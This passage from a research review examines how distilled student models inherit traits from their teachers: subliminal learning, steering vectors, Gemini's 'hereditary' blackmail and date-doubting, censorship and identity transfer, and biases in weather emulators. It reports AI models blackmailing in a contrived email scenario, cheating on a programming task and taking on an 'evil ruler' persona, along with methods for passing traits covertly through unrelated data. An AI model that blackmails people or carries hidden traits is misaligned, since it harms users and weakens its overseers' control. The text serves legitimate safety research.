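The same reasoning suggests that a teacher could transmit a trait without writing anything. Aden-Ali and colleagues took existing preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. They measured how much a system prompt raised a teacher's preference for the chosen response, and kept the pairs with the highest scores. Students trained on these pairs without the system prompt acquired the behaviour it described. Depending on the prompt, students answered in Spanish although the data contained no Spanish, favoured a particular animal, or took on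 the persona of an evil ruler. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the selected pairs, unlike number lists, also transmit traits to other student models.

This makes it harder to tell whether a student's feature came from the teacher or from the choice of data. If a developer uses one model to choose training examples for another, the second may take on the first one's traits even if it never trains on text the first one generated.

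### Learning the teacher's steering vector

Blank and colleagues looked for the effect inside the models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. They propose that a trait-inducing system prompt acts much like a steering vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Let h(s, x) be a model's activations at a given layer when it reads system prompt s followed by a number request x. The averages below are over many requests:

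v_teacher = average of [h_original(trait, x) − h_original(neutral, x)]

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral, x) − h_original(neutral, x)].

The vector v_teacher is the change that the trait prompt makes in the original model, and v_student is the change that training makes, measured with the same neutral prompt before and after. During training, v_student became steadily more similar to v_teacher. In a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

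Four interventions then tested whether these vectors caused the transfer.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add v_student to the original model | The model expresses the trait much more often |
| Reset the trained student's activations along v_student to the original model's values | More than half of the trait behaviour disappears |
| Remove v_teacher from the prompted teacher while it writes numbers | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
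| Add v_teacher to an unprompted model while it writes numbers | Students acquire the trait |

Blank and colleagues obtained similar results when the teacher wrote code or paraphrases, and when they trained the teacher to have its preference instead of prompting it. But the vectors only partly account for the student's liking for cats. Adding v_student to Qwen didn't fully reproduce it, and removing v_student from the student didn't fully eliminate it.

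The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added v_teacher to Qwen and recorded how often it named the animal. They separately trained a student on number lists from a teacher that loved the animal. The steered model's and the student's rates of naming the animal were correlated across animals (0.75). Steering never produced raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Steering did produce peacocks, and that preference transferred after ten passes of training but not after two. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation, but it was no longer detectable once they accounted for how strongly each teacher preferred its animal. The strength of the steering vector may therefore partly reflect the strength of the preference.

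Hadley and Gultepe are more sceptical that a single vector is enough. They compared students of teachers given a system prompt with students of teachers given a steering vector. Students of steered teachers reproduced the vector at the layer where the researchers had applied it, but students of prompted teachers didn't, even though their preferences were often as strong. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests to talk about each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the trait prompt's effect on number requests. A second result is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' findings. When Hadley and Gultepe froze the whole model and trained only one added vector on a prompted teacher's numbers, the trait did not reliably transfer. A system prompt changes activations at every layer, so a vector at one layer may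 capture too little of its effect.

Whether a student acquires the trait also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it can act in only a few directions, eight in most of their experiments. When they updated all the weights instead, the students didn't acquire the trait. Transfer also required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size and takes smaller steps where gradients are usually large. Students trained with plain gradient descent didn't acquire the trait, even when they fitted the numbers equally well.

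They traced this failure to a few parameters with very large gradients, which drowned out the small but consistent push along v_teacher. When they froze the 10% of parameters with the largest gradients and used the same step size for the rest, the trait transferred without Adam.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, likewise found that transfer depends on the rank of the correction, rising and then falling as the rank increases. But transfer requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser. Tang and colleagues obtained it in Pythia-160M by updating all the weights with plain gradient descent, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. Failure to transfer a trait with one set of training settings is therefore weak evidence that the data set doesn't carry it.

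### Directions that stand for nothing

Blank and colleagues then replaced the system prompt with vectors. Some had a clear meaning, such as talking like a pirate or being concise. Others were either randomly generated or picked at random from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They added each vector to a model while it wrote 100,000 number lists, then trained a student on those lists.

The student learned the teacher's vector every time, even when the vector was random. Within 1,000 training steps, the change in the student's activations had a cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with that vector. The student also got better at predicting the steered teacher's output, both on new number lists and on ordinary text. But its behaviour showed a recognisable trait only if adding the vector to the original model could produce that trait.

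For interpretability, this is the most important result about subliminal learning. Suppose a researcher has a student trained on numbers from a teacher that was steered with a random vector. Comparing the student with its base model would reveal a new direction in its activations. The teacher would have the same direction, and a control student trained on an unsteered model's numbers would not. Adding the direction to the base model would make its predictions more like the student's. By the usual tests, the direction is real, affects what the student does and came from the teacher. But it represents nothing, because it was picked at random, though someone who tried to label it might still come up with a plausible description.

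A teacher swap would show that the direction came from this teacher, but not whether it means anything. The researcher would have to check separately whether steering with it has a consistent effect on ordinary text. An owl direction would pass that check. The model learned the concept of owls from real text, but the preference for them exists only because somebody wrote a system prompt. The digit student's features pass a stricter check, since they give the right answers on real images. Training on unrelated outputs can transfer true, arbitrary or meaningless features, so knowing that a student acquired a feature this way isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

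### Limits of the evidence

Most of the traits in these experiments are simple. According to Nature Asia, the *Nature* paper describes this as a limitation and leaves open how more complex traits would transfer. Some of Blank and colleagues' students adopted a whole manner of speaking and answered a question about rivers with a haiku. But a base model can already write haiku, talk like a pirate or name an owl when asked, so the training may only have changed how readily it does so. The digit network did gain a new ability, but the network is tiny and the steering-vector account doesn't apply to it. When Blank and colleagues let a digit student change only its bias terms, which act like added vectors, it stayed close to chance.

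The training is also narrow. A typical student trains only on thousands of number lists from a single teacher. Nief and colleagues found that the effect often disappears when researchers test the student in a different context from the one it trained in. However, the standard tokens that mark conversation turns are sometimes enough to produce the effect.

With soft labels, the data are less unrelated to the trait than they look, because the student is trained on the teacher's probability for "bear" at every position, even if the text never mentions bears. In one such experiment, Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position in the training objective. Removing 43 tokens from that objective, the single-token spellings of ten animals' names, greatly reduced the transfer of a preference for bears but didn't eliminate it. They also found that two teachers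 with about equally strong preferences could pass on very different amounts, depending on where the preference appeared in their training documents. The strength of a trait in the teacher therefore doesn't reliably predict how much of it the student will inherit.

Shared weights make a large difference but aren't essential. Tang and colleagues compared Pythia models pretrained on the same text, varying whether the models started from the same random weights and whether they saw the text in the same order. They ran the number experiment with many training settings. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student and, in those cases, the typical gap in percentage points between the student and its matched control.

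| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different random weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 |

Small effects appeared even between different model families. The largest effects in Pythia often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, so they may overstate the effect in normal use. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, training on a Qwen teacher's numbers raised the rate of "cat" answers by 66 percentage points in a copy of the same model, but by less than one point in each of four Qwen models of other sizes.

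The risk therefore depends partly on how a developer built the student. DeepSeek's Llama student and its teacher R1 started from different base models, so the theorem doesn't apply. Mistral's students began as pruned copies of their teacher, and DistilGPT-2 began with half of its teacher's layers. Both cases come much closer to the theorem's conditions, though neither meets them exactly, so an unexplained feature in such a student is more likely to have come from its teacher through unrelated text.

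## Inherited behaviour in realistic training pipelines

Developers usually turn a pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it on many thousands of answers to ordinary requests rather than on lists of numbers. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and another model often writes the answers. Before this training, a cautious developer discards any answers that show unwanted behaviour. Experiments from 2026 show that students often acquire the behaviour anyway, even when the teacher had different starting weights, a case in which subliminal learning is usually weak or absent.

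### What fine-tuning contributes to Gemini

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team began by asking how much of the Gemini models' behaviour comes from supervised fine-tuning. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning but none of the later training, such as reinforcement learning, and compared them with the released versions. The tests measured how often the models refused harmless requests, complied with harmful ones, chose badly in ethical dilemmas and cheated on a programming task. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

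The two kinds of model scored about the same, so the later stages of training changed little on these tests. The comparison doesn't show how much pretraining and fine-tuning each contributed. The team doesn't extend the finding to other companies' models, or even to future versions of Gemini.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, the Google DeepMind team's June 2026 follow-up, examines three behaviours that the fine-tuned Gemini has and other models lack. The team calls them hereditary traits, meaning behaviours that pass from one model to another trained on its outputs. The first is negative emotion, which the researchers tested by repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong and having another language model rate the distress in its replies from 0 to 10. The second is doubt about the date. Given 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026, Gemini sometimes objected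 that it could not really be 2026. The third is blackmail, tested with a modified version of a contrived Anthropic scenario in which the model handles a company's email, discovers an executive's affair and can use it as leverage.

Filtering Gemini's fine-tuning data for negative emotion did not remove the trait. The team listed seven reasons a trait might persist after filtering.

| Where the trait comes from | Explanation |
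|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | Some answers contain traces of the trait that are too mild for the filter |
| The teacher's answers | Unrelated content transmits the trait, as in subliminal learning |
| The teacher's answers | The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts habits that pretraining text associates with Gemini |
| The teacher's answers | The answers all fit one kind of assistant, and assistants of that kind have the trait |
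| The prompts | No prompt resembles the test, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining |
| The prompts | Certain prompts make the student generalise oddly, however good the answers are |
| Pretraining | The trait is already fixed, and any fine-tuning data would bring it out |

Two of these explanations rely on the idea of a persona. On this view, a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning selects the character that best fits the data. The student also takes on that character's other habits, including some that do not appear in the fine-tuning data.

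### Same prompts, different teachers

The team devised a method called post-training diffing to choose between the explanations. It requires one training pipeline that produces a model with the traits and another that produces a model without them. The researchers used the pipelines of Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and swapped parts between them.

The researchers drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's fine-tuning data and assembled four sets of answers. One set was the answers Olmo's developers had used, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each wrote one of the other three. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately. The four students had the same starting weights and prompts, so only their teachers differed.

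Blackmail and doubt about the date persisted in the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not in the one trained on Olmo's original answers. The student's score also tended to follow the teacher's with the other teachers, so the teacher's answers are the main cause of these two traits. The researchers also count this as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights.

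However, the students doubted the date less often and blackmailed more often than their teachers did. A researcher who knew only a teacher's blackmail rate would have underestimated its student's.

Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, but it hardly depended on which teacher had answered them. Gemini's fine-tuning prompts therefore seem to contribute, either because they leave unclear how the model should react to criticism or because some of them provoke frustrated answers. The starting weights also matter, since Olmo showed clearly less negative emotion than Gemini when both pretrained models learned from the same Olmo data.

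Olmo's low blackmail score may reflect a lack of ability, because it almost never noticed that it could blackmail anyone. But the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and when it noticed, it was the least likely of them to take it. Its restraint therefore came at least partly from those answers.

### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

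The researchers then mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's. When they chose at random which model's answer to use for each prompt, doubt about the date rose steadily with Gemini's share. Blackmail rose faster at first, so a fairly small share of Gemini's answers was enough to produce it.

Next, the researchers guessed which prompts mattered most. They used a language model to pick out 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date (about 7% of the total) and 540 where either answer involved role play (about 5%). They then tested the effect of the date prompts on doubt about the date, and of the role-play prompts on blackmail. Both tests gave the same pattern.

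| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student have the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo's | No |

The third row shows why filtering fails here. If a developer deletes every prompt that involves a date, the student still trains on more than 9,000 other answers by Gemini and learns from them to doubt the date. If the developer instead keeps those prompts and substitutes Olmo's answers, the student sees hundreds of examples of a model accepting the date it is given, and these evidently outweigh the influence of Gemini's remaining answers.

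This also limits what a successful swap can show. The researchers describe the selected prompts as both sufficient and necessary for the trait, but Gemini's answers to them are not necessary in the ordinary sense, since the trait persists without them. A swap removes one influence and adds another, so to find out whether a set of answers is the only source of a trait, a researcher also has to delete those answers and retrain.

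The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to treat the test as role play, so a student that learns to role-play also learns to blackmail. But many other subsets of the data also changed the blackmail rate. In one run, the student learned from Olmo's answers to all prompts except 89 safety-related ones that either model had refused. For those, less than 1% of the data, it learned from Gemini's answers, and this raised the rate. Doubt about the date was tied to more specific data, and none of the other subsets the team tried affected it more than their size would predict.

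### Why the source is hard to find

The team chose its subsets by guesswork. A more systematic approach, training data attribution, scores each training example by how much it seems to contribute to a behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tried several such methods on Olmo. They took a checkpoint that had been through pretraining and a further stage rich in mathematics, code and instructions, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples from Olmo's data. They then looked for the sources of seven behaviours, including heavy use of bold type, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, refusing harmful requests and telling users that their feelings are valid.

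One method had a language model read and score each example, another used probes, and others compared activations or gradients. For each behaviour and method, Rosser and Lee removed the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores and retrained. This was usually no better than removing the same number at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not stop the student from telling people that their feelings were valid. Even deleting every bold marker from the data did not change the share of answers with bold type.

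A control experiment showed that the filtering methods can work when a distinct part of the data causes the behaviour. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing the half of the data that the language-model judge rated worst reduced this to zero, while removing a random half reduced it only to 13.9%.

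Training on programming problems alone produced most of the seven behaviours, including the liberal lean. Rosser and Lee suspect that the checkpoint already contained an assistant persona with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning data would bring it out. Even without fine-tuning, the checkpoint behaved more like the fine-tuned model when they started its reasoning with "Okay", and for some behaviours this closed the whole gap between the two. When they repeated two of the removals on an earlier checkpoint, which had seen less text of this kind, filtering worked somewhat better.

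Refusal was the exception. Training on programming problems didn't produce it, the opening "Okay" didn't bring it out, and filtering reduced it. Adding the highest-scoring quarter of the examples to the programming data restored it. Refusal is therefore the clearest case of a behaviour that fine-tuning taught the model. Most of the other behaviours would probably have appeared regardless of who wrote the answers, so they would be poor evidence about a teacher even though they emerged during distillation.

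In this study, a probe-based filter seemed to stop a student from citing ethical theories such as utilitarianism, but the result was misleading because that student had learned little from fine-tuning and resembled the original checkpoint on every other behaviour too. Researchers who remove data to get rid of a trait should check that the student still works as an assistant.

### A replication with open models

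Gemini's weights and training data are private, but another researcher repeated the main experiments with open models and released the results. In each experiment, a teacher answered about 20,000 of Olmo's prompts, and a student from a different model family trained on the answers using low-rank adaptation.

For negative emotion, the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is prone to despair when users tell it that it is wrong. The student, a pretrained Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, acquired a milder form of the trait even after a language model had removed every answer with the faintest sign of negative emotion. A stricter filter, which discarded every answer flagged in any of three passes, removed nearly twice as many answers but lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on the ten-point scale. A control student that learned from a Llama model scored lower. This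 difference remained when the researcher divided the scores by the length of the text, so longer answers did not explain it.

This differs from Google DeepMind's finding that the choice of teacher made little difference to negative emotion. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Gemma 3 shows the trait unusually strongly, whereas Gemini 3 Flash already showed more negative emotion than Olmo after the same training, which may have hidden a small effect of the teacher.

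The teacher in the blackmail experiment was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails in nearly every run of the test. Training on its answers raised the blackmail rate of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super from about 5% to 26%, with a range of 21% to 31% across the three training runs. About 4% of the prompts involved role play. Deleting these prompts left the rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with those of a Qwen model that rarely blackmails reduced it to 8.7%. This reproduces, with a different teacher and student, the contrast Google DeepMind found between deletion and replacement.

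Two other students of Gemma 4 did not learn to blackmail. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in at most 3%. The Llama model was too weak for the test and often produced gibberish, so its result shows little about its disposition. The Qwen model did engage with the scenario, and nobody has explained why it differed from Nemotron. One possible reason is that a developer had already fine-tuned Nemotron, while the Qwen model had only been pretrained.

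The clearest numbers concern political censorship. The teacher was a Qwen chatbot that denies about 44% of documented facts when asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The student was again the small Llama model, which denied about 1% before training. After training on the chatbot's answers to Olmo's prompts, it denied about 35%, even though a filter had removed everything related to sensitive Chinese topics. The filter flagged only four of the 20,000 examples.

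The researcher then added 660 questions about China, which made up about 3% of the data. When the Qwen chatbot answered them, the student's rate of false denials rose to 48%. When Gemma 3, a more honest model, answered them instead, the rate fell to about 5%, so this small share of the data outweighed whatever the student had picked up from the rest. It is still unclear what that was, but early follow-up work points to answers about politics in general, which the filter for Chinese topics would have missed.

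### A case in which censorship did not transfer

In July 2026 the American company CTGT, which sells specialised models to banks and other regulated firms, reported the opposite result. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, the student was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and the training data were about financial reasoning. Censorship in DeepSeek's models is well documented, and *R1dacted* (2025) had collected about 10,030 English prompts that reliably trigger it in R1.

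In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) needed to distinguish censorship of Chinese topics from a general reluctance to discuss unpleasant ones. They wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one about another country. For example, they paired a question about the famine of the Great Leap Forward with one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models from different American companies rated each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings for the 76 most political pairs.

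| Model | Questions about China | Matched questions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before this training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The measurements seem sound enough to have revealed a large transfer of censorship. CTGT ran DeepSeek's model on its own machines, because companies that host such models sometimes add their own censorship. Gorlla (cgorlla on Hacker News) reports in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* (2026) that the judges' ratings correlated at 0.948 with 96 human ratings.

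A small inherited gap might have gone undetected. CTGT also tested two versions of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, using about 35 valid pairs for each. Their average gaps were +3.74 and −3.16, a difference of almost seven points, although neither version was trained on answers from DeepSeek or any other Chinese model. The larger models had about twice as many valid pairs, so their averages are steadier, but an inherited gap one-twentieth the size of DeepSeek's would still be hard to detect.

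The training gave the student little chance to inherit anything. Readers of Gorlla's post objected that finance data would hardly transmit censorship, and one quoted the figures in CTGT's write-up, which were 220 training prompts and 176 training examples written by the student itself. Gorlla describes a method that finds the point where the student goes wrong, supplies a hint and trains on the next 100 tokens of the corrected answer. If every example yielded one such passage, the student trained on fewer than 18,000 tokens, whereas the Llama student in the replication trained on about 20,000 full answers.

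DeepSeek may also have contributed little of its own, since GPT-OSS-120B did equally well on finance problems when it learned from its own corrected answers. Semafor points out that the study covers only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. Gorlla replies to critics that companies usually distil models for narrow tasks like this one, and for those the result is reassuring. The result does not conflict with the replication, which used far more varied prompts, longer training and a small pretrained student with no settled way of answering political questions.

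CTGT plans to repeat the test with a student based on a Chinese model such as Qwen. That experiment will need a careful baseline, because in the open replication the pretrained Qwen model already gave many censored answers before any distillation. The researcher therefore used Llama for that part of the work.

### Students that take on a teacher's name

A student may also inherit its teacher's stated identity. In a 2026 experiment, researchers collected several models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions and removed every example that named an AI model or company. They then fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers and asked them questions such as "who do you work for?"

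The pretrained version of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model claimed to be GPT, OpenAI's model, in 25.6% of its replies. That share was 45.5% after training on answers written by people and 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's answers. The model claimed to be Anthropic's Claude in 2.8% of replies after training on the human answers and in 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. Without the human-answer control, a researcher might have attributed the whole rise from 25.6% to 70.5% to GPT-4o, even though almost half of it occurred without a teacher model.

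The association between style and name probably comes from pretraining. Olmo's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only 65,831 times, and DeepSeek's answers hardly changed what the student called itself. Pythia, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, showed no effect from GPT-4o's answers. Students also tended to name older, more famous versions of their teachers. A feature for "I am Claude" in a student trained on Claude's answers would therefore depend on those answers and on what people and other models had written about Claude on the web.

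The effect seems to depend mainly on the style of Claude's answers. When the researchers had another model rewrite those answers in caveman-style broken English, the effect nearly disappeared in two of the three students. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, a little under half of it remained.

A follow-up experiment complicates this. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote answers in imitation of the others, and three students were trained on those answers. The students' style followed the imitated model, shifting the output of a classifier trained to recognise the three teachers by about 11 percentage points towards that model. But the students claimed to be the imitated model only 0.3 points more often, while they claimed to be the actual writer 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers did.

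The researchers cautiously conclude that style and identity pass to the student through partly different features. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the imitations were incomplete. In 35 of 36 cases, the classifier still attributed the student's writing mainly to the model that had produced the training data, so the student may have learned to identify that model from the same remaining signs. The caveman rewriting would have removed most of those signs, which would explain its much larger effect.

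A model can adopt its teacher's name without adopting its views. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen chatbot claimed to be Claude in about 40% of replies. But it kept its own positions on 20 sensitive questions about China. In all five of its answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, while Claude called the island's status contested. This was a small test with one training run, but it resembles CTGT's result, in which another chatbot kept its earlier political answers.

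### Weighing the explanations

The simplest explanation, and the hardest to rule out, is that filters miss mild traces. Language-model judges can overlook a discouraged tone or a habit of questioning documents. But if this were the whole explanation, stricter filtering should have reduced Gemma's negative emotion more than it did. Of the additional answers it removed, 93% never scored above 2 out of 10. To explain the result, the remaining traces would have to be even milder, or so widespread that no filter could remove them without discarding most of the data.

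Persona selection explains more of the results, including the political lean of a student trained only on code and how 89 answers to safety-related prompts affected blackmail. But the results fit poorly with the version in which students act like Gemini because they have concluded that they are Gemini. Under that version, all three of Google DeepMind's traits should have responded to the teacher swap in the same way, and they did not. The open replication tested a similar idea by removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google. The student stopped identifying as Gemma but was just as negative. If a persona is responsible, it is more likely to be a general type of assistant than a named one. That would make the theory difficult to test, because almost any pair of traits could belong to some type.

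Prompts that leave behaviour open help explain why deletion fails in so many of these experiments. A student with no examples about dates still has to respond to a document from 2026, so it extrapolates from the teacher's other answers or from its pretraining. This explanation is compatible with the other two, since the extrapolation could rely on mild traces or on a persona. It also fits the success of replacement, which supplies the missing examples. Open prompts may be most of the explanation for negative emotion in Gemini, although Google DeepMind did not pursue that trait further.

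A feature in the student could have arisen in any of these ways, but nearly all of these experiments measured only behaviour. Gemini 3 Flash and its teacher might both give answers questioning whether it is 2026, but for different internal reasons. For instance, the teacher might have a feature for its own training cutoff, while the student has learned to treat such documents as fiction. A natural next step is to compare the internals of two students that differ only in the source of their answers to the 734 prompts about dates, since they share their starting weights, their prompts and more than 90% of their training answers.

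In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found a direction inside students of DeepSeek R1 that is connected with suppressing the students' written reasoning. They treat this suppression as a form of censorship. To trace the direction to R1, a researcher would have to look for it in the original Qwen and Llama models and in students of an uncensored teacher.

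## Emulators of weather, physics and other simulated worlds

Researchers can compare a student emulator with both its teacher and the truth, which they can seldom do with a language model. Thermometers, balloons and satellites measure the weather independently of the teacher, and researchers know the exact equations for a simulated fluid or planet. In the experiments on Gemini, researchers could compare a student only with its teacher, because there is no correct amount of distress for a chatbot.

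### A teacher built from forecasts and measurements

Nearly all AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis in which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) blends observations with its own physical model. ECMWF had about 0.75 million observations a day for 1979 and about 24 million a day by 2019, according to *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026).

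*The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information and its Impact* (2026) describes a "model-of-a-model" dependency, in which emulators trained on ERA5 can reproduce the biases of ECMWF's model, especially where observations are sparse.

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared seven leading emulators with 458 ground stations in India. The emulators' errors in surface temperature and wind were 15–45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Some of this gap would remain even if ERA5, their teacher, were perfect, because a station measures one spot and an emulator predicts an average over a grid cell many kilometres wide.

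But the emulators also tended to agree best with the data they were trained on. Aurora, which learned from sixteen sets of model output, agreed best with one of those sets, ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's emulator, agreed best with ERA5 for forecasts of up to a day. At longer ranges it agreed best with the high-resolution forecasts, probably because its developers had fine-tuned it on five years of those forecasts.

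Rain shows the teacher's influence most clearly. ERA5 uses no rainfall measurements from India, so its Indian rain comes largely from the physical model. Rainfall predictions from GraphCast and ECMWF's own emulator, AIFS, correlated more strongly with ERA5's rain than with rain gauges. Compared with the gauges, the emulators predicted weak rain too often and moderate or heavy rain too rarely, but their rainfall distribution closely matched ERA5's. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the gauges miss some rain. Still, a rainfall feature in one of these emulators may describe ECMWF's treatment of clouds better than it describes the monsoon.

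### When the record is wrong

A known error in ERA5 lets researchers test what a student inherits. Christensen and colleagues found one by accident while studying GraphCast's mistakes. At 06:00 UTC on about 7% of days from 2014 to 2016, GraphCast's forecast for the Ethiopian Highlands was up to 5°C colder than ERA5. The error was in ERA5, whose surface temperature jumped on those mornings while its temperatures higher up did not.

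The cause was a group of weather stations that often skip the 06:00 report and send one at 09:00, around local noon, when it is much warmer. The procedure for surface temperature allows reports up to three hours late but compares them with the forecast for 06:00. It normally rejects the 09:00 reports because they differ from that forecast by more than the 7.5°C limit. Occasionally the difference falls just below the limit, and the record becomes too warm across a region about 1,000 kilometres wide.

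GraphCast's training data included these mornings, yet it mostly did not reproduce the error. Its training objective may be enough to explain this. Suppose the record is 3°C too warm on a random 7% of mornings. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is then the mean, which is too warm by

0.07 × 3 = 0.21°C.

On mornings without the error, GraphCast's forecasts for the region were 0.14°C too warm, while its forecasts for land in general were slightly too cold. Only about 1% of land regions of the same size had a larger warm bias, though about 9% had a cold bias at least as large. GraphCast thus resembles a student that averages over its teacher's noise and becomes more accurate than the teacher.

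The errors were partly predictable, because they were more likely on days with a small difference between day and night temperatures, yet GraphCast still largely ignored them. Christensen and colleagues suggest that it may have detected the mismatch between the surface and the air above. Even when they started forecasts from a faulty morning, the forecasts six hours later were only about 0.1°C colder than those started from normal mornings.

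A bias that lasts for years can't average out in this way. ERA5 is too cold in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006, and ECMWF has issued a corrected version, ERA5.1. *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2025) describes FM-Cast, an emulator that forecasts abrupt warmings high above the poles. Retraining it with the corrected data for those years changed its forecasts. This is a small teacher swap, but an imperfect one, because joining corrected and uncorrected years can create artificial jumps in the data, and both the jumps and the removal of the bias may have affected the forecasts.

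### Features inside GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in the weather emulator GraphCast. GraphCast predicts the atmosphere's state six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. Internally, it represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, with 512 numbers at each point. They ran GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2019 and trained the autoencoder on activations from the eighth of GraphCast's sixteen layers. The autoencoder had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at any mesh point.

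Some features followed familiar weather patterns, including tropical cyclones, the band of heavy rain near the equator, and atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow streams of moist air. Others followed the time of day, such as one active over dry regions in the early morning. Two tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives as input nor predicts.

To test the cyclone feature, the researchers used maps on which people had marked cyclones between 2019 and 2021. They trained a separate probe on each feature to predict whether a point lay inside a cyclone. The best feature's probe had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 means the probe finds every cyclone point with no false alarms. Only about one point in 10,000 was inside a cyclone, so this is far better than chance. The best probe on any one of the 512 numbers scored 0.01.

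They then ran ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021, multiplying the feature's activation at every step by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Larger factors gave stronger winds and lower pressure, and smaller factors weakened the storm. The storm kept roughly the same path except at the largest factor, which made it grow without limit.

An intervention could raise the wind speed without making the rest of the storm consistent with it. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore checked the balance of forces around the eye, which should approximately satisfy

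g·∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f·v.

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the speed of the wind circling it, g the strength of gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The researchers calculated the wind that the pressure field implied and compared it with the wind in the forecast. The two agreed well for moderate changes to the feature. The forecasts also roughly conserved mass and kept pressure in balance with the weight of the air above. They acknowledge that later layers may have repaired an unphysical change, in which case these checks reveal more about those layers than about the feature.

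They also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and yearly rhythms too, because the input data have them, so a rhythm alone isn't evidence that GraphCast learned anything. But these features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe and had much less to do with weather. In the trained GraphCast, some features followed the emulator's mesh, in which some points have more connections than others. These features come from the student's design and would be misleading on a weather map.

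For the most part, these experiments could not distinguish the atmosphere from ERA5. ECMWF's model enforces the balance between pressure and the weight of air by construction, so a perfect copy of that model would pass the same check. ERA5 is also too coarse to resolve the inner part of a hurricane. Christensen and colleagues put its effective resolution at about 250 kilometres, much wider than a hurricane's eye. The cyclone feature could therefore locate real storms correctly and still encode the weaker, smoother versions of them found in the reanalysis.

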